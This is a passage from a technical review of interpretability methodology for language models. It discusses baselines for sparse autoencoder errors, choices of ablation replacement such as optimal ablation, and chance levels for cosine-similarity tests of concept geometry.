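Mixture directions affected the output less than the earlier directions containing $-x$, but more than isotropic ones. Real and covariance-matched mixtures had almost the same effect. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that subtracting the original activation had probably influenced the earlier result for real activations. Heimersheim and Mendel's report now includes a note expressing less confidence in that result.

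Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's comparison and confirmed the gap between SAE reconstructions and isotropic noise. Compared with the mixture baselines, however, the reconstructions' KL was no longer pathologically high. In layer 6, it was nearly the same as the covariance-matched baseline's KL for SAEs with a range of L0 values, but the agreement varied considerably between layers. These results compare averages, and Lee and Heimersheim found a less clear pattern in the individual curves.

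One mismatch remains, because an SAE's error also removes some of the original activation $x$. If the reconstruction has the best scale, the error is on average perpendicular to the reconstruction, and its cosine similarity with $-x$ is $\sqrt{u}$, where $u$ is the unexplained share of the squared norm. This gives 0.44 when 19% is unexplained. The cosine should be near zero for a mixture direction, and it is 0.71 for the direction towards a target of equal length at right angles to $x$. A closer baseline would use a mixture direction but give it the same component along $x$ as the SAE's error. The perturbed activation would then match the reconstruction's length and its cosine similarity with $x$, as well as its distance from $x$.

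### Whether a matched baseline hides a real defect

The choice of baseline affects how much damage counts as normal, but not how much the error damages the predictions. The mixture baseline sets the normal level high. The model uses differences between activations to tell one text from another, so an error that does as much damage as a typical difference may still be serious.

Suppose activations vary equally in 20 of 100 dimensions, and only 10 of those 20 affect the output. The table below shows the KL divergence from SAE errors of the same length, relative to each baseline.

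| Where the SAE's errors fall | Relative to isotropic noise | Relative to matched noise |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the 10 harmless dimensions that vary | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly across all 20 dimensions that vary | 5 | 1 |
| Only in the 10 influential dimensions | 10 | 2 |

With matched noise, an SAE that treats harmful and harmless errors alike gets a ratio of 1. The usual training loss also treats them alike, because squared error depends only on an error's length. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between the SAE's objective and the model's predictive geometry, although its experiments do not compute that geometry.

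End-to-end SAEs train on the KL divergence of the model's output instead of relying on reconstruction error alone. When Lee and Heimersheim scaled the errors of standard SAEs to different lengths, the effect stayed close to that of the mixture baseline. The errors of end-to-end SAEs did little damage up to a length of about 50, and much more beyond it. So a dictionary's errors can be less harmful than a mixture of activations, though this may be because the dictionary makes the model compute the same output in a different way.

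Higher KL divergence from SAE errors than from isotropic noise could even be a good sign. If an SAE has the right concept directions but slightly wrong strengths, all its errors fall along directions that later layers use. Isotropic noise has only a small component along those directions, so later layers may suppress it. The excess is therefore compatible with both a good dictionary and one that is missing important concepts.

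### What the errors contain

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) trained a linear map to predict each SAE error from the original activation, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance, which they summarise as about half. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that this figure is an average over the error's coordinates, which can differ from the share of the error's total variance that the map predicts.

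Some of this predictability would be there anyway, because an activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error. If no rescaling can improve the reconstruction, then after subtracting means $\mathbb{E}[x\cdot e] = \mathbb{E}\|e\|^2$, where $e = x - \hat{x}$. If $u$ now denotes the unexplained share of the activations' variance, predicting the error as $u\,x$ explains a share $u$ of the error's variance. With 19% of the activations' variance unexplained, a linear map can therefore predict at least 19% of the error's variance, even if no direction is missing from the dictionary. This minimum falls as reconstruction improves, so comparisons between SAEs need to allow for it, including O'Neill and colleagues' comparison of medical and general-purpose SAEs.

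Shrinkage probably doesn't account for most of what Engels and colleagues found. They checked whether the map was only undoing shrinkage, which would give the predicted errors a cosine similarity near 1 with the activations. The similarity was about 0.5, so only about a quarter of the predicted errors' squared length lay along the activations. They suggest that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

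In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider at the same L0. This nonlinear part was also harder to decompose. A new SAE trained on it left about 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part.

Engels and colleagues measured the damage from each part of the error by adding that part back to the reconstruction and checking how much the model's predictions improved. Both parts helped roughly in proportion to their size. This counts against the idea that one unusual component causes most of the harm, and it fits the mixture result reasonably well. The result doesn't show that the errors are harmless or random. The linear part may contain concepts that a better dictionary could learn, even if its damage per unit of length is ordinary.

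However, the size of an error does not always reflect its importance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a study that traced how information flows through a model after replacing parts of it with a sparse dictionary. Reconstruction errors carried 39% of the influence along the traced paths. There is no established way to convert such a figure into a share of activation variance.

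### Testing directions against stronger baselines

More recently, *Finding features in Transformers* (2026) tested the directions of SAE latents against a stronger random baseline, made from differences between activations for unrelated prompts. It also tested contrastive directions, each the average difference between activations for matched prompts, such as English sentences and their Mandarin equivalents. In three models, the contrastive directions changed late-layer activations after a much smaller rotation than the random ones did, but the SAE directions looked similar to the random ones in most cases. The SAE directions might have looked special against an isotropic baseline, since Lee and Heimersheim found that SAE directions in GPT-2 all had more effect than isotropic noise.

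Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found another problem with a common random baseline in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. The effects of different directions on KL divergence varied by a factor of up to about 70, so some directions could not reach a single threshold based on random directions, while others crossed it almost immediately.

They compared two directions with mixtures of the same two directions, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each one, and summarised the result as an exponent $p$. A purely quadratic response, like the KL approximation, gives $p = 2$ if the two directions don't interact. An exponent above 2 means mixtures need a larger perturbation than either direction alone, as expected if the model responds specially to the individual directions.

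In the online version of the paper, the average exponent is 2.42 for contrastive directions and 2.28 for the most active SAE latents, compared with 2.05 for random differences built the same way as the contrastive directions and 2.03 for isotropic directions. By this measure, SAE latents differ from random directions, even though their raw sensitivity may look ordinary.

Interactions between directions could produce an artifact in the fitted exponent. Suppose the response is quadratic, but an even mixture has 10% less effect than the sum of its parts. Fitting the even mixture would then give an exponent of about 2.4. Reversing one direction would turn the partial cancellation into reinforcement and lower the exponent to about 1.8. Measuring each pair with and without the reversal would help rule out this artifact.

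### Deciding what to match

A baseline should match the tested perturbation in any property that could explain the result without the claimed defect, but not in the property the claim is about. For SAE reconstructions, the choice of baseline depends on what an excess over it is supposed to prove.

| Random replacement | What it matches | What extra damage from the SAE would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | Distance | The errors favour influential directions, possibly just because activations vary there |
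| Mixture of two other activations | Distance and the usual directions of variation | The errors are worse than ordinary differences between activations |
| The SAE's error on another token, rescaled | Distance and the SAE's usual error directions | The errors are especially harmful for the token where they occur |

The last baseline is useful because an SAE's errors need not vary the same way as the activations. Suppose the activations have variances of 9 and 1 along two directions, and an SAE leaves an error variance of 0.5 in each. On average, covariance-matched noise puts 90% of its squared length into the first direction, but the SAE's error puts only half there.

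Researchers can also match additional properties one at a time to see which of them matter. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) did this with artificial activations in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They moved real activations in equal steps towards various targets and recorded the step at which the final layer changed fastest. On average, this was about step 41 for real targets and step 52 for covariance-matched random ones. It was step 50 for targets made from SAE latents that were active about as often as the real ones, and step 43 when the cosine similarities between latents were matched as well.

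Part of that last improvement came from distance, because the more closely matched targets were also nearer to the starting points. The gap between the two kinds of artificial target narrowed when Giglemiani and colleagues made the steps proportional to the distance. Plateaus were less pronounced around even the best artificial activations than around real ones, so a baseline that works for one diagnostic may not work for another.

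Each additional property on which the noise is matched to the SAE's error removes a possible artifact, but it may also hide part of the defect. If the noise matched the error in every respect, it would be the error itself, and the ratio would be 1 for any SAE, however bad.

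## Choosing what stands in for a removed component

Researchers often measure how much a network relies on a component by ablation, which means removing the component and measuring how much the network's predictions get worse. Later layers still need an input where the component's output used to be, so the researcher has to put something in its place. The measured damage therefore includes both the loss of the component's information and the effect of the replacement. The replacement may be a value that never occurred in training, which can make an unimportant component look essential.

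### What loss recovered compares an SAE with

The choice of replacement also affects loss recovered, the score that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used to compare Gated and standard SAEs. Its formula is

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L$ is the model's average loss with the SAE's reconstructions, with the original activations, or with zeros in place of the activations.

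Suppose an SAE's reconstructions raise a model's loss from 3.3 to 3.6. For illustration, suppose also that replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 11, close to the 10.8 that comes from guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The SAE then scores $1 - 0.3/7.7 = 96\%$. If the baseline is the average activation instead, and this gives a loss of 7 (also an illustrative figure), the same SAE scores $1 - 0.3/3.7 = 92\%$.

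The zero baseline also inflates the scores of very bad SAEs. An SAE that outputs the average activation for every token gives a loss of 7, so it scores 0% against the average activation but 52% against zeros.

Neither baseline shows how much a rise of 0.3 matters. On the Pile, a large public collection of text, it is roughly the gap in loss between Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-410M, which is about a seventh of the size. The comparison is loose because losses depend on the text and the tokenizer, but it gives a very different impression from "96% recovered". Similarly, Gao and colleagues reported that substituting their largest SAE's reconstructions raised GPT-4's loss to about what a tenth of its training compute would have achieved.

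For SAEs on the same layer, model and text, the denominator is constant, so loss recovered ranks them correctly with either baseline. Comparisons between layers are less reliable because the denominator differs. If zeroing one attention layer's output raises the loss by only 0.1, an SAE there that raises it by 0.03 scores 70%. The SAE in the earlier example raises the loss ten times as much but scores 96%. Reporting the raw losses next to the percentage avoids this problem.

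### Four replacements in a small network

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input chosen at random. Optimal ablation, proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), replaces it with the constant that harms the model's performance least.

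Suppose a component outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 3 on the other half, and the rest of the network squares that number, so the final output is 1 or 9. The table below gives the average squared change in the final output under each replacement. The last column is for an otherwise identical network whose component outputs −3 and 3.

| Replacement | Component outputs 1 or 3 | Component outputs −3 or 3 |
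|---|---|---|
| Zero | 41 | 81 |
| Mean | 17 | 81 |
| Resample | 32 | 0 |
| Optimal | 16 | 0 |

In the first network, the best constant is $\sqrt{5}$, which gives a final output of 5, halfway between 1 and 9. No constant can do less damage than 16, so that much damage comes from losing the component's information. Zero ablation adds another 25 because zero is far from any value the component normally produces.

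In the second network, the final output is always 9, so the component's information makes no difference. Mean ablation still gives a damage of 81 because the average of −3 and 3 is 0, a value the component never takes. Resampling gives the right answer here but doubles the damage in the first network, where it often swaps in the value for the wrong kind of input. So neither method is always safer.

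If the rest of the network were linear and damage were measured as squared error, the mean would be the best constant replacement. Li and Janson therefore describe their method as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear networks.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson begin with the question an importance score should answer: how well could this model have done on a task without this component? They require a replacement that carries no information about the current input. If $M(X)$ is the model's normal prediction and $M(X;a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, the optimal constant is

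$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X;a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where the average is over inputs from the task and, for language models, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence from the original predictions. There is no closed formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the optimal constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so they can at best equal it. The damage from resampling is an average over many constants, and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

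Replacing a component's output can harm a model's performance in two ways. Deletion is the damage from losing the component's information. Spoofing is the damage from inserting false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network into a state that no real input produces. Suppose a model has to choose between two labels and depends entirely on one component. If it loses that component's information and splits its probability evenly, its loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If it receives the component's output for the other label, it becomes certain of the wrong answer and its loss is infinite.

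All replacements that ignore the input delete the same information, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation comes from spoofing. The optimal constant may still cause some spoofing, since a component might have no value that is neutral for the network.

Li and Janson measured the difference in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They removed, one at a time, each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks (the parts that process each token separately). For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this account, spoofing caused between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the damage the older methods measured.

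The choice of replacement also changed which components looked important. The reference for comparison was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This replacement fits the rest of the sentence, so it should cause less spoofing, but someone has to write suitable altered sentences for every task. The rank correlation with the counterfactual results was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

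Counterfactual and optimal ablation still give different results for some components. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 89% of the damage under counterfactual ablation, but the mean damage over all components was 0.0035 under optimal ablation and 0.0296 under counterfactual ablation. A minority of components must therefore have looked far more important under counterfactual ablation.

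The choice of replacement matters even more for circuits, small sets of components and connections that are meant to account for a behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. For IOI circuits that kept 1,000 of 32,491 connections, optimal ablation did 32% less damage than counterfactual ablation, 62% less than mean ablation and 88% less than resampling. A separate search chose the best circuit for each method.

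Li and Janson compared these searches with an IOI circuit that earlier researchers worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did 29% less damage than the handmade one. Under the other methods, even circuits smaller than the handmade one did 84–85% less damage than it did. They take this as support for optimal ablation, because a circuit based on a thorough study of the model should be close to the best. That is plausible, but it assumes the handmade circuit is nearly right, which is what a circuit evaluation should test.

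A third experiment located where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. It disrupted the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restored the original outputs of a few layers, and measured how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returned. The established method disrupts the subject with Gaussian noise, which leaves some information about the subject behind. With noise, restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability. With an optimal constant, the peak was 42.6%. In a range of middle layers, noise gave the higher average recovery, 7.0% compared with 1.7% for the constant. The optimal constant therefore showed a much sharper contrast between layers.

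One weakness of optimal ablation is that its fitted constants can adapt the network to the task as a whole, even though they carry no information about individual inputs. A circuit that cuts connections from every head and MLP block in GPT-2 small involves about 18,000 fitted numbers. Li and Janson acknowledge that the method may activate mechanisms the model did not previously rely on, but they think a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task because these would waste capacity. However, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for backup heads in GPT-2 small on this same task, so at least some redundancy exists.

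### Image models and the choice of blank pixels

Image researchers face the same problem when they test attribution methods, which score each pixel by its importance to a model's classification. The pixel-deletion test replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and checks how quickly the model's output for the class falls. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 15 methods on an ImageNet classifier, using 11 replacements that included zeros, averages, noise and shuffled patches. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement.

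Even in a linear model, the choice of replacement value can affect which attribution methods a metric favours. Suppose the output is $x_1 + 3x_2$, with $x_1 = 6$ and $x_2 = 1$. Replacing the first pixel with zero lowers the output by 6, and replacing the second lowers it by 3. Replacing pixels with zero therefore favours methods that rank them by weight times value, which in a linear model are Gradient-Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE. If the replacement instead lowers each pixel by 0.5 on average, the output falls by an average of 0.5 for the first pixel and 1.5 for the second. This favours Saliency and SmoothGrad, which rank pixels by weight alone.

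Picard and colleagues state the second result for added noise between 0 and 1, but that noise raises pixel values on average. In the example, adding it to the second pixel would raise the output most, so Saliency's order would be the worst. The result holds for noise with a negative average. This error doesn't change their broader point, because with either kind of noise the pixel values no longer affect the ranking.

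The pixel-insertion test works in reverse, starting from a blank image and restoring the most important pixels first. Its rankings were much more stable, but this may be because the replacements shared a fault. About 80% of the test's score came from images that were far from the training data in the model's representation, and Picard and colleagues suggest that the test mainly rewards methods that restore a normal-looking image quickly.

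Their comparison also found that replacements that removed more information produced more abnormal images, a trade-off similar to the one between deletion and spoofing. Filling the gap with a generative model doesn't solve this. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generative model asked to replace the snow will probably paint more snow, which leaves the information in the image.

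The proposed remedy is a separate blank image for each classifier. The image keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at its average for the dataset, while its phases are adjusted until the activations just before the classifier's last layer are as close to zero as possible. The last layer's output then comes almost entirely from its fixed offsets. This gave a better trade-off than the other replacements. However, it assumes that zero is a neutral value at that layer, and an activation near zero might itself be unusual for a real image.

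### Different questions about the same component

Some researchers would object to ranking replacements, because each one measures something different. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, makes this difference precise by splitting a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If a head adds the same vector on every input, zero ablation may do great damage, while mean ablation will do none. Both results are correct, since the network needs the vector but the head conveys nothing about the input.

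The study uses zero ablation partly because the versions of mean ablation tested barely separated one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on those heads, which is suitably cautious. But zero may be a more abnormal value for some heads than for others, so the sharper separation alone is not a reason to prefer zero ablation.

The objection is a good reason to state the question first, but the readings still aren't interchangeable. If most of the damage comes from spoofing, it doesn't measure how much information the component supplies. Optimal ablation can mislead too, by understating a component's importance. Every IOI sentence calls for a name, so a fitted constant can supply the general signal to produce one. A head that normally supplies that signal would look unimportant, as it would under mean ablation on the same sentences.

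Training with dropout could make zero a neutral replacement. Dropout sets random components to zero during training, so the network learns to treat zero as missing information. But as Li and Janson point out, this produces a different model, and it encourages the model to spread each computation over many components, which makes them harder to study separately.

### What recent circuit studies do

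Circuit studies from 2025 and 2026 have not settled on one replacement, but many repeat their main result with a second one. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model sees examples of addition in which every answer is one too high, and learns to add the extra one. Removing a set of heads lowered its accuracy on this task to 0% and raised its accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. Zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement tailored to each problem all gave this result. Generic disruption is unlikely to turn consistently shifted answers into correct ones, so spoofing is a poor explanation for the result.

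A matched control can also reduce the problem. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured the damage from zeroing a circuit, then subtracted the damage from zeroing a random set with the same number and types of components. Both sets receive the same unnatural value, so the subtraction cancels some of the spoofing, though perhaps not all of it. When they repeated the work with mean ablation, the accuracy drops under the two replacements correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks.

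The main finding still held after the change. With one of the two methods for finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Under mean ablation, the difference was 1.6 points. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points, and 6.9 points under mean ablation.

Other studies use mean ablation as the main test. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), for example, uses zeros only as a sensitivity check. In one model, a comparison set of heads preserved more accuracy than the circuit did on several languages when all other heads were zeroed. But removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The study suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference, so a high score didn't prove that the remaining heads were the important ones.

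*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also validates its circuits with mean ablation, but acknowledges that this is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other text. In early attempts, part of the causal scrubbing test was much harder to pass. Some of the difficulty may come from real gaps in the circuits, but some could come from spoofing, since resampling did nearly twice as much damage as mean ablation in the first small network above.

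Disagreement between replacements needs to be interpreted as carefully as agreement. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for copying common and rare tokens in five Pythia models. The circuits looked different, so the researchers tested whether the connections found for only one frequency range worked best in that range. Under resampling, these connections raised accuracy by 0.016 to 0.029 more in their own range than in others, a small but statistically significant advantage. The advantage was not reliable under zero and mean ablation, and the researchers attribute it to resampling.

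Bayat Makou and colleagues' results give only weak support for that explanation. Zero ablation reduced the three larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left almost no room for an advantage to appear. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was 0.05 to 0.07, larger than under resampling but too uncertain to be significant. The broader conclusion is better supported, because most of any measurable benefit from the connections carried over to the other frequency ranges whichever replacement the researchers used.

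*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effect of a fixed set of heads under removal and under activation swaps in two directions. It doesn't assume that one circuit will be right for all three interventions.

Redundancy can mislead an ablation study whichever replacement is used. If a backup head takes over when the main head fails, removing either one alone may do little damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested how well two rankings identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone scored 0.60 with zeros as the replacement, 0.75 with the mean, 0.69 with resampling and 0.70 with Gaussian noise. Ranking them by their effect when other heads were also missing scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements.

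## Subtracting what high dimension and small samples produce by chance

Ablations and perturbations change what the network computes, but many other diagnostics only compare vectors, such as two concept directions, the latents of two SAEs or the activations of two networks. Unrelated vectors rarely score exactly zero. The score they get by chance depends on how many dimensions and samples there are and on how many candidates the researcher searched. In the cases below, it ranges from almost zero to about 0.9.

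### Random cosines

If two independent random vectors in $d$ dimensions are equally likely to point in any direction, their cosine similarity has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change their cosine, so we can turn the first until it lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first entry of the second vector, once that vector is scaled to length 1. The squares of the scaled vector's $d$ entries add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$. Since the cosine has a mean of zero by symmetry, its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is 0.022 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, so two concept vectors in that space would be nearly orthogonal by chance alone.

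Activations rarely point in every direction equally often. If their covariance is $\Sigma$, the squared cosine of two unrelated vectors with zero mean averages about $1/d_{\text{eff}}$, where

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

is the effective dimension. Suppose 20 of 2,048 directions share 90% of the variance equally, and the rest share the remainder. The effective dimension is then only about 25, and random cosines have a standard deviation of 0.20. A mean that nobody subtracted matters even more. If it accounts for half the squared norm, unrelated vectors have an average cosine of about 0.5.

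*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three standard deviations as its threshold for a significant cosine between text embeddings, which comes to 0.108 in 768 dimensions. About 0.3% of random pairs exceed this threshold if every direction is equally likely, but more than half would if the embeddings had an effective dimension of 25.

### What whitening does to any set of vectors

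Whitening removes both complications. It subtracts the mean $\bar\gamma$ from each vector $\gamma$ and rescales the space so that the variance is 1 in every direction:

$$g = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\gamma - \bar\gamma).$$

It also pushes vectors apart, whatever they represent. If $n$ whitened vectors have about the same length, unit covariance alone fixes their root-mean-square cosine over all pairs at

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{(n-1)\,d}} .$$

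For Gemma-2B's 256,000 tokens, this is 0.022, the same as for random vectors. A trained model's typical cosine can't be large, though some pairs can still have large cosines.

With enough dimensions, even the individual pairs have no freedom left. Put $n$ centred vectors in the rows of a matrix $X$, and suppose that they are as independent as centring allows, which requires at least $n-1$ dimensions. After whitening, their table of dot products is

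$$n\,X(X^\top X)^{+}X^\top = n\left(I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right),$$

where $^+$ marks a pseudo-inverse and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Every diagonal entry is $n-1$ and every other entry is $-1$, so every pair has a cosine of exactly $-1/(n-1)$. Three tokens always end up 120 degrees apart, even if two of them began as near-synonyms.

### Hierarchies and polytopes

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) made a claim about orthogonality in a whitened space of unembedding vectors. A language model has one unembedding vector for each token, and the dot product of that vector with the final activation is the token's logit. They used whitening to estimate a space in which, under their theory, concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are perpendicular.

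They reason that adding a vector for "animal" to the final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. From this they prove that

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}},$$

so the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular refinement. They also represent a category such as {mammal, bird, fish} as a polytope, a solid whose corners are the concept vectors. If the model can set the probabilities of the category's members freely, the polytope is a simplex, which means a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent.

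To test this, they estimated vectors for 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. In Gemma-2B, the cosine between a parent concept's vector and the child vector minus the parent vector was close to zero. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on concepts that should not have this structure. For emotions, they expected joy words to fall on the negative side of a sadness axis, but the words were spread around zero. Made-up categories of about 100 unrelated words each ("toaster", "penguin", "jelly") produced the same perpendicular arrangement and the same simplices. When they replaced the unembeddings with random, untrained ones, the plots still looked similar. They concluded that the published results were trivially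 true in high dimensions.

The emotion test is the weakest of the three. Park and colleagues' theory predicts that words outside a concept project to about zero on its vector, so finding joy words near zero on the sadness vector fits chance as well as it fits the theory. Joy and sadness are both emotions, so under the theory their vectors share an emotion component and should have a positive cosine rather than be perpendicular.

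The nonsense categories are harder to dismiss. Golechha and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented hierarchy. Six letters, a to f, have perpendicular vectors of length 1. The letters a, b and c are "bleggs", and a alone is a "lant". If each concept's vector is the average of its members' vectors, the blegg vector is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0,0,0)$ and the lant vector is $(1,0,0,0,0,0)$. The lant vector minus the blegg vector is $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,0,0,0)$, which is exactly perpendicular to the blegg vector even though both concepts are meaningless.

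### The null reading of the hierarchy test

The $1/\sqrt{d}$ rule does not explain this result, because it assumes independent vectors, and the parent and the child-minus-parent difference both contain the parent. If the child and parent are unrelated and equally long, their dot product is about zero and the cosine in the hierarchy test is about $-0.71$. The cosine is zero only if the child contains the whole parent vector. This can happen either because mammals really share what animals have in common, or because the researcher computed the animal vector from a list that includes all the mammal words.

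The 2025 version of Park and colleagues' paper includes controls for this. In one, they paired each child with a randomly chosen parent and got cosines far from zero. They correctly infer that high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. But unrelated vectors would give such values anyway, so this control can't rule out the overlap between word lists as an explanation.

They also ran a control that does address the overlap, shuffling the unembeddings among the tokens, which destroys meaning but keeps every word list intact. They then repeated the analysis with 70% of each concept's words, drawn independently for each concept, so the child's words were no longer all in the parent's list.

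| Measurement | Trained unembeddings | Shuffled unembeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of held-out words on their concept's vector (1 is ideal) | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Cosine between sibling concepts | Higher for close relatives | Near 0 |
| Parent against child-minus-parent, all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Parent against child-minus-parent, 70% samples | Near 0 | Clearly negative |

The third row carries no information about meaning, since the null reading equals the prediction. Sampling moves the null. If the words are unrelated, each concept vector is an average over a share $q$ of its words, and the parent has $r$ times as many words as the child, the expected cosine is about

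$$-\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{r+1-2q}} .$$

The formula gives zero when all the words are used ($q = 1$). With 70% of them, it gives $-0.24$ for a parent twice the child's size and $-0.10$ for one ten times the size. Park and colleagues point out that even $-0.2$ is far from zero in a space this large. The formula accounts for the size of the shift, though it is only a guide because their estimator is more elaborate than an average. The trained unembeddings stayed near zero when the null moved away from zero, so overlapping lists can't be the whole explanation.

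However, the surviving claim is narrower than it looks. When a parent's children divide its words among them, the parent's average is the weighted average of the children's. The dot products in the test must then average zero over the children, whatever the words mean. The informative result is that each child's dot product is also near zero, which requires the children to share the parent's direction to about the same degree.

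The claim that concept vectors predict held-out words is well supported, because shuffling removes the effect completely. The simplices alone are not evidence. Three random points almost never fall on a line, nor four on a plane, so nearly any set of concept vectors forms a simplex in 2,048 dimensions. The theory makes a more specific prediction, that the words of each category cluster at its corner of the simplex, but the controls don't test this for polytopes.

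Park and colleagues also report that adding the plant-to-animal vector changed the logit difference between plant and animal words by 5.13 on average, but the difference between mammal and reptile words by only $-0.06$. Each change is another dot product, between the added vector and a difference of unembeddings, so it is the same in every context. They computed it with the full word lists, so overlap alone would put the mammal-reptile change near zero.

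### What a real effect is evidence for

Geometry that exceeds chance can still have a simpler cause than the one proposed. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observed that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They built artificial embeddings from that fact alone, modeling co-occurrence as falling exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. Parent and child-minus-parent vectors were nearly perpendicular in these embeddings too, but not in a baseline with shuffled parents. They conclude that the geometry is real but need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

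Nava and Wyart's theory also predicts how the variance should be arranged. In a family tree of organisms, the leading directions should separate plants from animals, and later ones should separate birds from fish. They tested this on many WordNet trees of 15 words each by measuring how much the top $k$ directions of the real embeddings overlap with the top $k$ predicted ones. Two random sets of $k$ directions in a 15-dimensional space overlap by $k/15$ on average, so five directions score 0.33 by chance. Nava and Wyart subtracted this baseline and also compared the result with shuffled words. A simple word-embedding model and Gemma-2B both clearly exceeded the baselines.

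The role of whitening is less settled. Without it, the cosines in Park and colleagues' hierarchy test are no longer close to zero. They take this as support for their choice of space, but a critic could argue that whitening produces the result. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) devised a control that could help test this objection. It stretches the space by the same amounts as whitening, but along random directions.

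They used it for a different task, carrying a concept direction from one language to another. Over 68 combinations of model and language pair, real whitening beat a method without whitening 50.3% of the time, and the randomised version beat it 51.0% of the time. So the specific directions made no measurable difference. But both versions won only about half the time, which left almost no benefit for the directions to explain. Applying the same randomisation to the WordNet concepts would test the disputed claim more directly.

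### Best matches between dictionaries

Researchers also search for similar vectors when they compare SAEs trained from different random starting points. If two such SAEs learn the same latents, the latents are more likely to reflect the model than an accident of training. A common score, mean maximum cosine similarity, takes each latent in one SAE, finds its highest cosine with any latent in the other, and averages these values.

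Searching raises the chance level. A random cosine exceeds $t$ with a probability of roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$, so among $m$ candidates about $m\,e^{-dt^2/2}$ exceed it. Setting that number to 1 gives the typical size of the largest:

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}} .$$

For 16,384 latents in 512 dimensions, the approximation gives 0.19, which is more than four times the standard deviation of a single random cosine. A more exact calculation gives about 0.18.

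A chance baseline has to take its maximum over as many candidates as the real search does. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, simulated 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions and found a largest cosine of 0.09 across all half a billion pairs. The best chance match for one given latent would be about 0.07. When comparing two SAEs, *Llama Scope* uses the appropriate baseline, the best-match similarity between two random dictionaries of the same size.

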